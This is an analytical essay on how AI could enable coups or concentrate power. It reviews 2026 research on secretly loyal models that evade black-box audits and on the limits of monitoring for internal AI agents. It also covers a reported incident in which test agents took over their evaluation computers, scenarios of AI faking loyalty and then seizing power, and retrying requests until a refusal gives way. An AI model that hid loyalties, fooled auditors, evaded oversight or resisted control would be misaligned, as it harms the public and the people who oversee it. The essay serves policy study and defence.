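*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. That uncertainty matters because plotters trying to capture an army's weapons would have to break into some of the best-defended systems in the country.

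In a joint statement on 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that they expect advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote (*Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, NSA, 2026). They describe this as a business risk, and their advice includes fixing flaws faster and limiting who can access important systems.

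The Russian news site Life.ru ran a headline saying the Five Eyes had warned that AI would be able to overthrow governments within months, but the statement doesn't mention overthrowing governments. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* was closer to the statement, but it reported that models capable of wreaking havoc were months away from public release, when the agencies had given no date for any release. The agencies' warning supports Forethought's premise about hacking, but it contains no data that outsiders can check and doesn't cover strategy or weapons.

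### Who can use the strongest models?

Forethought predicted in 2025 that companies would keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026. The first organisations to get access included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers could exploit them.

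This was a sensible precaution, but it let one company decide who could defend themselves with the new model. A plotter would need exclusive access, though, and this wasn't exclusive. Anthropic's partners included Google, one of its main competitors, and in June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, for general use. The US government's temporary ban on foreign users that month also showed that a company doesn't have the final say over access.

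The models that companies use internally are harder to judge. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. AI led 26% of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. AI "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them.

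Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI escaping human control, but their figures also matter for coups. If AI agents do the work and other AI systems check it, an executive who wanted to misuse the agents would have fewer employees to hide the misuse from. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but this protects less against a dishonest executive than against a disobedient AI system, because senior executives are among those people.

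Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead a company is. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far was redacted from the published version. A company could therefore have a lead that outsiders don't know about, but this isn't evidence that any company does.

### Can someone hide a loyalty in an AI system?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) showed on a small scale that AI models can be trained to have a hidden loyalty. They trained openly available models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% when the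 politician was someone else.

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty by talking to the models. When the auditors didn't know which politician to ask about, the simpler methods never found it, and a more advanced automated auditor couldn't reliably tell the altered models from normal ones. When they knew the politician, the best of the simpler methods found the loyalty in 17% of attempts. When they knew everything about the loyalty, even unaltered models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal, so auditors could also wrongly accuse a normal model.

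Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model read samples of the data and identified examples that Lamerton and Roger had planted, although it became less precise as the planted examples made up a smaller share of the data. But this only helps auditors who get the real data, and an executive who had inserted a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to give them different data.

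These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and they encouraged other people to act rather than carrying out a long plan. The auditors also didn't examine the models' internal workings, which might have revealed more. The experiment shows that testing a model from outside isn't enough, but not that anyone could hide a general loyalty in a leading model for years.

A widely used product may already have shown a mild form of undisclosed favouritism. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, mentions a leading model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed the behaviour, and it doesn't establish that anyone trained the model to serve that person.

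Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that AI systems develop by accident. The person creating a secret loyalty will probably need to instruct a research AI to do it, so a company can watch for this by monitoring what its staff ask those systems to do. The likely beneficiaries are also few enough that auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. Banerjee counts about 25 senior officials and executives who deserve close attention, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes technical staff with access to training.

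Lamerton and Roger's results make the last suggestion less reassuring, because knowing the right name raised their detection rate only modestly. Banerjee's idea of having different companies' models check one another looks stronger. If two models each had an independent 5% chance of being loyal to the same plotter, there would be a 0.25% chance that both were. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to do the checking.

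### Would competition prevent it?

At present, rival companies limit how much power any of them can gain. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in AI capability. If one company used its AI to attack a government, that government could use the others' AI to defend itself. Openly available models spread capability further.

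Competition between AI companies is a good defence against a plotter who relies on having better technology than everyone else. It does much less to stop a president whose army already has robots that obey him, because access to a rival company's AI doesn't give anyone else control of those robots. Wider access to AI also helps more plotters. A group of officers who could not otherwise break into the army's communications might do so with an openly available model, though they would still need other soldiers to follow them.

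*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared capability is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone doesn't show that catastrophe would follow. Anyone predicting a permanent seizure of power also has to explain why courts, elections and other ways of correcting abuses would fail. Forethought answers that these corrections depend on people whom AI could replace. That is convincing only if AI has already replaced many of them before the coup begins.

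The present balance between companies might not last if AI greatly speeds up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose a company's capability doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival on the same path but three months behind would have a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's capability as growth sped up.

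| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 times |

If capability instead doubled every year, the leader's advantage would stay at 1.2 times. The numbers are invented, and growth like that in the table would have to slow before the end of the second year, when the formula reaches infinity. But the example shows why a three-month lead might be harmless now but dangerous later.

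Nobody knows which pattern AI progress will follow. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, probably with help from the company's own AI. One speedup doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. AI research also requires experiments, which take computing power and time, and a project can't go much faster than its slowest step. If progress is steadier, governments will have more time to notice and respond to a dangerous lead.

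### Soldiers, bases and horses

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) argues that armed forces will be hard to capture with software. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which generally isn't connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

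Armies also replace old equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear forces used floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019. Today's military drones mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them. This suggests that the three of Forethought's five routes that require widespread autonomous weapons are still some way off.

Steckler is writing about AI that rebels against everyone, and his argument works less well against human plotters. Such an AI would have to deal with the whole army, whereas plotters have often needed only a few battalions in the capital, as long as the rest of the army stayed in barracks. A president who acquired a small automated guard wouldn't have to replace the equipment on 750 bases. In Manila and Moscow, the attacks failed because the men ordered to carry them out refused. If other officers knew that the president's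 guard couldn't refuse, they would think his self-coup more likely to succeed.

The plan to build a secret army looks least plausible in the near future. A company would need factories, raw materials and large numbers of robots, and its suppliers and neighbours would probably notice. It would also need engineers for now, though *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports an AI researcher's prediction that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous.

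### What if the AI keeps the power?

A plotter who relies on AI to seize power might end up handing power to the AI. If the AI systems have goals of their own, they could cooperate during the coup and then remove the person who ordered it. This risk might deter sensible plotters.

Forethought accepts that few people would attempt a coup with AI that was obviously disobedient, but plotters may not be able to tell whether their AI is loyal. They could carry out a successful coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal, and lose power to it later. The danger of losing control would then deter only the most cautious plotters, if any, and the rest of the population would face both a coup and an AI takeover.

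Some researchers think AI could attempt a takeover without any human plotter. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, cites an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to seize full control. He warns that a group of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own will, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without having one.

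AI rebellion and AI-enabled coups call for partly different defences, and work on only one could make the other worse. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it will rebel, but also makes it more useful to plotters. An AI system that refuses illegal orders is safer in the hands of a dishonest president, but the army then has to trust the system to judge which orders are illegal. That is risky if its judgement is poor or its goals are bad. AXRP presented AI-enabled coups as a risk that could be comparable in importance to AI with harmful goals of its own.

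Human supervision may also be too slow for either problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that. A delay that long could decide a coup if AI were giving orders to an army.

### How likely is it?

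Some researchers have published probabilities, but for different events:

| Source | Event | Assumption | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | AI far surpasses humans this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it | About 23% |
| nonplus | The same, by routes that involve only an AI company's leaders | The same | About 8% |
| Christiano | AI becomes powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year | Nobody slows AI development | 1 in 3 |
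| Christiano | AI takes over | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the first two figures, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) gives the third. None of them is the probability of a coup in a particular country. One of the two largest routes in the 23% is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which needn't involve a coup anywhere. The 23% is also conditional on the assumptions, so someone who gave them a 50% chance of coming true would count only about 12 percentage points towards the overall risk. Christiano's figure of 1 in 3 is about what AI could do, not whether it would try.

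nonplus says openly that the estimates have wide ranges and mix gut feelings with a simple model, which also relies on gut feelings. Breakthrough Journal criticises probabilities of this kind for seeming more precise and better grounded than they are. That is a fair criticism, since no one has ever seized a state this way and there is no record to check the numbers against.

The reasoning behind the numbers is more useful than the numbers. nonplus thinks most of the risk involves a head of government, because a company acting alone would have to get past a government that can see its power growing and can stop it. One of the two largest routes is a democratic leader working with a leading AI company. Recent self-coups fit this view better than they fit the idea of a chief executive seizing power with a secret robot army. Yoon and Bolsonaro already held office, and each lacked enough people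 willing to carry out his plan.

If a few people with advanced AI could seize a state, disagreements between governments and AI companies can help prevent it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fell out after the company asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It showed that a company could refuse a government's terms, and how much pressure a government could apply in return. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, according to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He suggested joint oversight by several elected governments.

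These estimates should rise if an army deploys large numbers of autonomous weapons that a single leader could command without anyone else's approval. They should also rise if a company gets a year ahead of its rivals, or exempts its executives from the monitoring that applies to other staff. The discovery of a deliberate secret loyalty in a widely used model would also be strong evidence for raising them, because it would show that someone had both the motive and the ability to create one.

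The estimates should fall if auditors learn to reliably find hidden loyalties in large models, including ones that other researchers have tried hard to conceal. They should also fall if AI takes over most research at the leading companies and the gaps between them still don't widen. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect to hand over their entire research process to AI in 2027 or 2028, so it may soon be possible to test whether small leads grow.

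## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

Governments and companies already use safeguards against fakes, so there is some evidence about how well these work. There is much less evidence about the rules meant to stop AI systems, or the people who control them, from taking part in a coup.

### Official channels

A government can tell people in advance where its genuine statements will appear, as Nigeria's military headquarters did when it disowned the fake video of General Oluyede. This costs almost nothing and lets people check whether a video is on the right account instead of judging whether it looks real. iAfrica calls this advice close to the only defence available in Nigeria. Nobody has measured how many soldiers or voters follow it.

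The headquarters listed accounts on Facebook, X, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube, so it would lose all of them if plotters cut the internet. It also relies on those companies to keep impostors out. X used to give blue checkmarks to people whose identity it had confirmed, but later began selling them. The European Commission decided that this deceived users and exposed them to impersonation, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X now calls the checkmarks "premium" instead of "verified".

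An official channel can't make people trust the officials who use it. When Gabon's government released a genuine video of President Bongo, many people still thought it was fake.

### Labels on AI-made content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI companies to embed signals that software can detect in their systems' output. Businesses and professionals must also visibly label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text on public affairs that no editor has properly reviewed. National authorities enforce most of these rules and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. By the end of July, about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). The Commission considers the code adequate, but Mondaq's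 *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* (2026) notes that signing it doesn't prove that a company obeys the law. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the hidden signals, so it is too early to judge the law by its results.

*EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (Santos and Castellanos, 2026) describes several gaps in the Act. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, although they make many of the fakes that spread most widely. Anyone can strip an openly available model of the signals that identify its output as AI-generated, and labels often disappear when people edit and reshare a video. Police don't have to disclose a deepfake when the law authorises them to use it against crime, and Santos and Castellanos worry that countries with weaker safeguards will copy this exemption.

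The law covers some foreigners whose AI output reaches the EU. The Burkinabe schoolboy who faked a French coup might count as a professional because he made money from his videos, but a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from him. His video eventually carried a label anyway.

Platforms also miss much of the material they have promised to label. An Indicator reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, March 2026). LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. A plotter could make a label even less likely by choosing a tool that adds no signals identifying its output as AI-generated. Detection software is not a reliable fallback, since Indicator found detectors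 for only six of 13 companies in August and fooled five of them.

Suppose half the political videos on a platform are AI-made and no genuine ones carry a label. If the platform labels 67% of the AI-made videos, an unlabelled video still has a 25% chance of being AI-made. At Instagram's labelling rate, the chance is 46%, barely below the 50% chance for any political video on the platform. People may still treat a missing label as a sign that a video is genuine. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which unlabelled items became more credible when others carried warnings, even after participants had heard how the labelling worked.

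### What a warning does to viewers

Even a clear warning removes only part of a deepfake's influence. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe, and made a deepfake of the same scene. In one experiment, 275 Americans each watched one version and rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Those who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise gave an average rating of −0.29.

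| Video | No warning | Reminder that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed almost two thirds of the deepfake's effect, and the general reminder did about as well. But the reminder also made people believe the real confession less. Falsely calling the real video a deepfake removed more than a third of its effect. A government could therefore benefit a great deal from getting genuine footage of soldiers shooting protesters labelled as AI-made.

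Each group had only about 40 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the fictional setting may explain some of the results. A larger experiment with 1,250 people in Britain, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), also found that warnings only partly worked. Most participants watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw the video did.

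Labels may do even less against propaganda. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with British adults, found that an AI label made text about a policy seem less accurate but had no detectable effect on support for the policy. Similarly, the Kenyan student liked the Traoré videos even though he knew they weren't real.

### Rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest thing to a law against using fake accounts to simulate a crowd. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including coordinated fake accounts and disinformation spread by recommendation systems. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but its cases take years.

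| Company | Subject of the case | Start | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | About two years before the fine | €120 million fine in December 2025, under appeal |
| Meta | Scam advertisements, including AI imitations of public figures | April 2024 | Preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 |
| TikTok | Interference in Romania's election | December 2024 | Still under investigation in October 2026 |

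Romania voted again and swore in a president long before the European Commission's case against TikTok was close to a decision. A Commission spokesman quoted in Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* says the aim is to ensure that election results reflect only the citizens' choice. The Commission is now collecting evidence from other European elections, Dima (2026) reports in *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă în ancheta Comisiei Europene*. The investigation may improve how platforms behave in future elections, but it is too slow to help during a coup.

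The European Commission is preparing a protocol for major incidents of online manipulation. In its counterterrorism plan, *ProtectEU* (2026), it also promises a framework that would let police and platforms work together before a crisis fully develops. Either could shorten the delay, but neither has been tested in a real coup attempt.

The case against Meta is about financial fraud, but some of the remedies could also help against political fakes. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and make it easier to report suspicious advertisements in bulk, according to bdnews24's *Meta faces fines* (2026).

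President Trump called the fine on X censorship. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support X's appeal, arguing that the European Commission was trying to extend its authority over American companies. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The censorship charge is weak here because the fine was for transparency failures and did not require X to delete anyone's opinions. X has agreed to give researchers more data, subject to an independent audit, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. The charge would be stronger if the Commission punished a platform for failing to suppress "coordinated" posts that turned out to come from real protesters.

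### Laws against fakes can be used on critics

In May 2026 police in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí arrested two journalists and a content creator under a new law on AI-made images and voices. They had shared an AI-made video linking the state's governor to a criminal organisation. Noroeste's *Encarcelan a tres periodistas en SLP por videos de IA* (2026) reports that, according to the campaign group Article 19, none of the three made the material. Press freedom groups also say the three posted it before the law took effect. The two journalists left prison in June after accepting responsibility, and ten others faced arrest warrants.

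Indonesian police arrested a man in August over an AI-altered video of President Prabowo Subianto that predicted chaos under his rule. He said he wanted to go viral, and he faces up to 12 years in prison, according to JPNN's *Polda Jabar Ciduk Karyawan Swasta Manipulator Video Presiden Prabowo* (2026).

Officials can also blame the wrong person. When a faked recording of Nigeria's President Bola Tinubu spread in May 2026, his office wanted an activist known as VeryDarkMan prosecuted. Pulse Nigeria's *‘Banditry is a structured plan to keep the nation in fear’* (2026) reports that someone else had taken the activist's video and added the fake voice. Police later arrested another man.

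Whoever takes power next also inherits any law against online falsehoods. Mali adopted its cybercrime law in 2019, a year before soldiers overthrew the president. In June 2026 the military government used it to arrest two journalists, one of whom had criticized misuse of the law, according to CPJ's *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026). Rules that require companies to label content seem safer than rules that let police jail people for sharing it, particularly where courts are weak.

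The EU has delayed the part of the AI Act that deals most directly with surveillance. The rules for high-risk systems, including those that identify people by their faces or bodies, will now apply from December 2027, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026).

### AI that refuses to help

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models points out that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed many people's cooperation. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply to them, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution rules out helping with the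 most extreme seizures of power, whatever argument someone makes.

The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not all of its specialised ones, which matters if an army buys one of those. It also tells Claude not to report people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Forethought would instead have AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. An alert could stop a plot that a refusal would only hinder, but a false alert could lead to an investigation of innocent people.

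OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) lists the five values on which the guidance now rests: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Faithfulness to intent could lead a model to help a president planning a self-coup, so much depends on those boundaries and on how the model weighs human agency against the president's orders.

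OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Relying on judgement is sensible for preventing coups, since nobody can list every form that a coup might take. But a model that relies on judgement is harder to predict than one that follows a fixed rule, and plotters are more likely to give up if they know that the model will refuse to help.

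In *Law-Following AI* (2025), legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. Forethought agrees, but would also bar AI agents from helping anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, because doing so may not be illegal.

There is little evidence on whether models would refuse to help with a real coup. Most of the tests described earlier concerned terrorism, and the safeguards often failed. Requests from a head of state would be harder to recognise as misuse than requests from terrorists. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like lobbying or ordinary security work, and the pattern may show only over many conversations.

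A plotter can also repeat a request that a model has refused. If the model refuses an illegal request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a plotter who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. At 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. Unlike a soldier, a model might not remember the earlier attempts, so Forethought wants companies to keep logs and review them for patterns. Because reviewing logs afterwards does little good if a single reply can launch an attack, Forethought argues that armies shouldn't deploy such systems until they are far more reliable than they were in 2025.

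If every officer knew that the army's robots would reliably refuse to attack parliament, and knew that the other officers knew it too, each would expect a self-coup to fail. Publishing the robots' rules would help create that common knowledge, if people believed the robots followed them.

### The problem of judging legitimacy

Forethought admits that it isn't clear how an AI system should interpret the law when parties make contradictory claims. If South Korea's police had relied on AI to find the 14 people on the martial law list, the AI would have had minutes to decide whether the search was legal. The country's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency, and the Constitutional Court did not rule on Yoon's declaration until four months later.

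A narrow rule that AI systems must never help stop a legislature, court or election commission from doing its work might have been enough in Seoul. The judges who convicted Yoon drew the line in much the same place. In Romania, though, the Constitutional Court ordered officials to cancel a run-off two days before it was due, and an AI system that refused to help them would have obstructed the court. Plotters could also exploit such a rule by showing the system a forged ruling.

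An AI system that refuses to take sides can also help plotters. President Talon of Benin had a few hours to organise his defence and ask for foreign help. If his government had depended on an AI system that declined to act until it was clear who was president, the plotters would have gained the time they needed.

AI systems that strictly obeyed the law would also hurt people who have good reason to rebel. Iran's authorities treated the January 2026 protests as a crime, so an AI system that followed Iranian law might have refused even to translate an appeal for help. Some legal systems allow for this problem. Germany's constitution, for example, gives Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. But an AI system would still have to decide whether any other remedy was available.

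Anthropic's questions about process, accountability and openness work better in the case of Iran than a rule of obeying whatever law is in force. They also give an American company some influence over which governments and rebellions in other countries get help. That influence is limited as long as officials can do the work themselves when a model refuses. It would be much greater in a state that had replaced most of its officials with one company's models.

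### Checks on companies and presidents

Rules for models don't bind company leaders who can use a version without those rules. Forethought therefore proposes checks on the people in charge to address the risk factors described earlier (singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access).

| Remedy | What it involves | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it | Auditors may know less about hiding loyalties than the company does |
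| Divided duties | Separate teams write the rules, turn them into training data and train the model | It slows the work, and members of different teams could conspire |
| Shared access | Several independent groups can use the most advanced capabilities | Some capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands |
| Limits on military AI | Several suppliers, and no single person in command of enough machines for a coup | Suppliers may all depend on the same underlying AI |
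| Limits on government AI | No use for a party's advantage, with oversight from outside the executive | The ruling party may control the overseers |

Audits have the best experimental support. In an experiment that Forethought cites, teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. Lamerton and Roger's later results also suggest that auditors need training data. A company can make tampering easier to notice by storing a digital fingerprint of a finished model and regularly checking the model against it, but this won't reveal a secret loyalty that someone inserted during training.

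Forethought would give different groups access to different AI capabilities. Hacking tools would go first to people who defend important systems, and AI research tools to employees and auditors. Most strategic advice could go to the public, while several government bodies would oversee weapons research. Forethought would also avoid merging all advanced AI work into one national project unless other risks made it necessary. A merger could reduce the pressure to race and make models harder to steal, but it would leave nobody outside the project with comparable AI to check its work.

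*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes similar controls on the models that companies use internally. Staff would get different levels of access according to need, and a technical team and a board would supervise. Before using a model internally, companies would tell selected officials what it could do, perhaps in exchange for energy and better security. The paper reviewed more than 20 laws passed or proposed in the US and the EU and concluded that the word "deploy" could usually cover internal use, so regulators might not always need new legislation.

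Telling only the president's staff about a powerful model could make a self-coup easier. Forethought proposes also telling legislators from all major parties, which is a better safeguard but makes leaks more likely. The other checks also have drawbacks, since reviews slow down research and a court could demand a company's logs as evidence against it.

A determined leader could remove many of these checks. Forethought replies that many of the people who might seize power could be opportunists, who would act only if they happened to get the chance. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and Yoon first raised the idea of emergency powers months before he used them.

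### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Forethought sees contracts as a promising check because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But it can punish the supplier, as the US defence department did in 2026. When Anthropic asked for the assurances described earlier, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

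Two courts reached different conclusions, partly because the government had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

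The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but few Americans have any say over an AI company's terms. An army also can't safely depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw a model during a war. Forethought itself warns that company leaders could use their influence over military AI to seize power, so the judges' concern about that influence is plausible.

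Anthropic argues that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, and that the law doesn't yet account for what AI can learn from data about ordinary citizens. Both uses it objected to would also make a self-coup easier. If the government can punish a company for raising such objections, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic's case is weak evidence that contracts can restrain a president. The company could refuse, but only by accepting serious consequences, and a government can look for a less demanding supplier. Congress could do more by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, because these would apply to every supplier and to the president.

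### Who controls Anthropic?

The government's objection raises the question of who could stop Anthropic's own leaders. The company's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, gives public shareholders almost no control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Its trustees are not allowed to own the company's stock directly, so they have less to gain from a risky decision that raises the share price. On almost every other matter, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share, which they hold through a company.

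The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, so as few as three people could end up with a majority of the votes. This protects the company from investors who would sacrifice safety for profit, but does less to protect the public from the founders. The trust could use its board majority against a founder who misused the company's AI, but the trustees would first have to find out about it. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

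Formal control of a company can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Employees could use the same power against a leader who attempted a coup, though they would lose much of it if AI took over their work.

### Courts, soldiers and neighbours

Some of the best-tested defences, such as courts, don't need AI. Courts in South Korea and Brazil convicted former presidents, which gives later leaders a reason to expect punishment. But courts usually act after the danger has passed, and they rely on others to carry out their orders. They also stop being a safeguard if a leader fills them with loyalists first, as in Davidson's example of Venezuela.

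Soldiers can act sooner, by refusing illegal orders. German law forbids soldiers to follow an order if doing so would be a crime, and American soldiers have a duty to obey only lawful orders. In Seoul most senior commanders obeyed anyway, and people below them caused the delay. Training soldiers to recognise an illegal order is inexpensive, although an army can't function if soldiers question every command. The subject is also politically sensitive. When six Democratic members of Congress reminded American troops in November 2025 that they could refuse illegal orders, President Trump accused the members of sedition.

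Foreign governments can make a coup less rewarding. The African Union suspends member states after coups, and its charter on democracy bars those responsible from standing in the elections that follow. The union has not enforced this ban consistently. It suspended Gabon in 2023 but readmitted the country in April 2025, after the coup leader, Oligui Nguema, won a presidential election.

ECOWAS, the West African bloc, has gone further. In January 2017 its troops entered the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to leave office, and he went into exile within days. After Niger's coup in 2023, the bloc closed borders, froze assets and threatened to invade, while Nigeria cut off much of the country's electricity. These measures hurt ordinary people but did not remove the junta. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024, and a year later Niger, Mali and Burkina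 Faso left the bloc.

The earlier example of the provincial officer suggests why troops worked better than sanctions. If the officer expected sanctions to halve the value of a successful coup, from 2 to 1, the threshold for joining would rise only from 67% to 73%. Troops at the border reduce the coup's chance of success. Sanctions may still have deterred some coups that nobody heard about, but they did not prevent Africa's run of coup attempts since 2020. Outside pressure also depends on neighbours strong enough to apply it. Nigeria could send warplanes to Benin, but no regional bloc could do the same to the United States or China.
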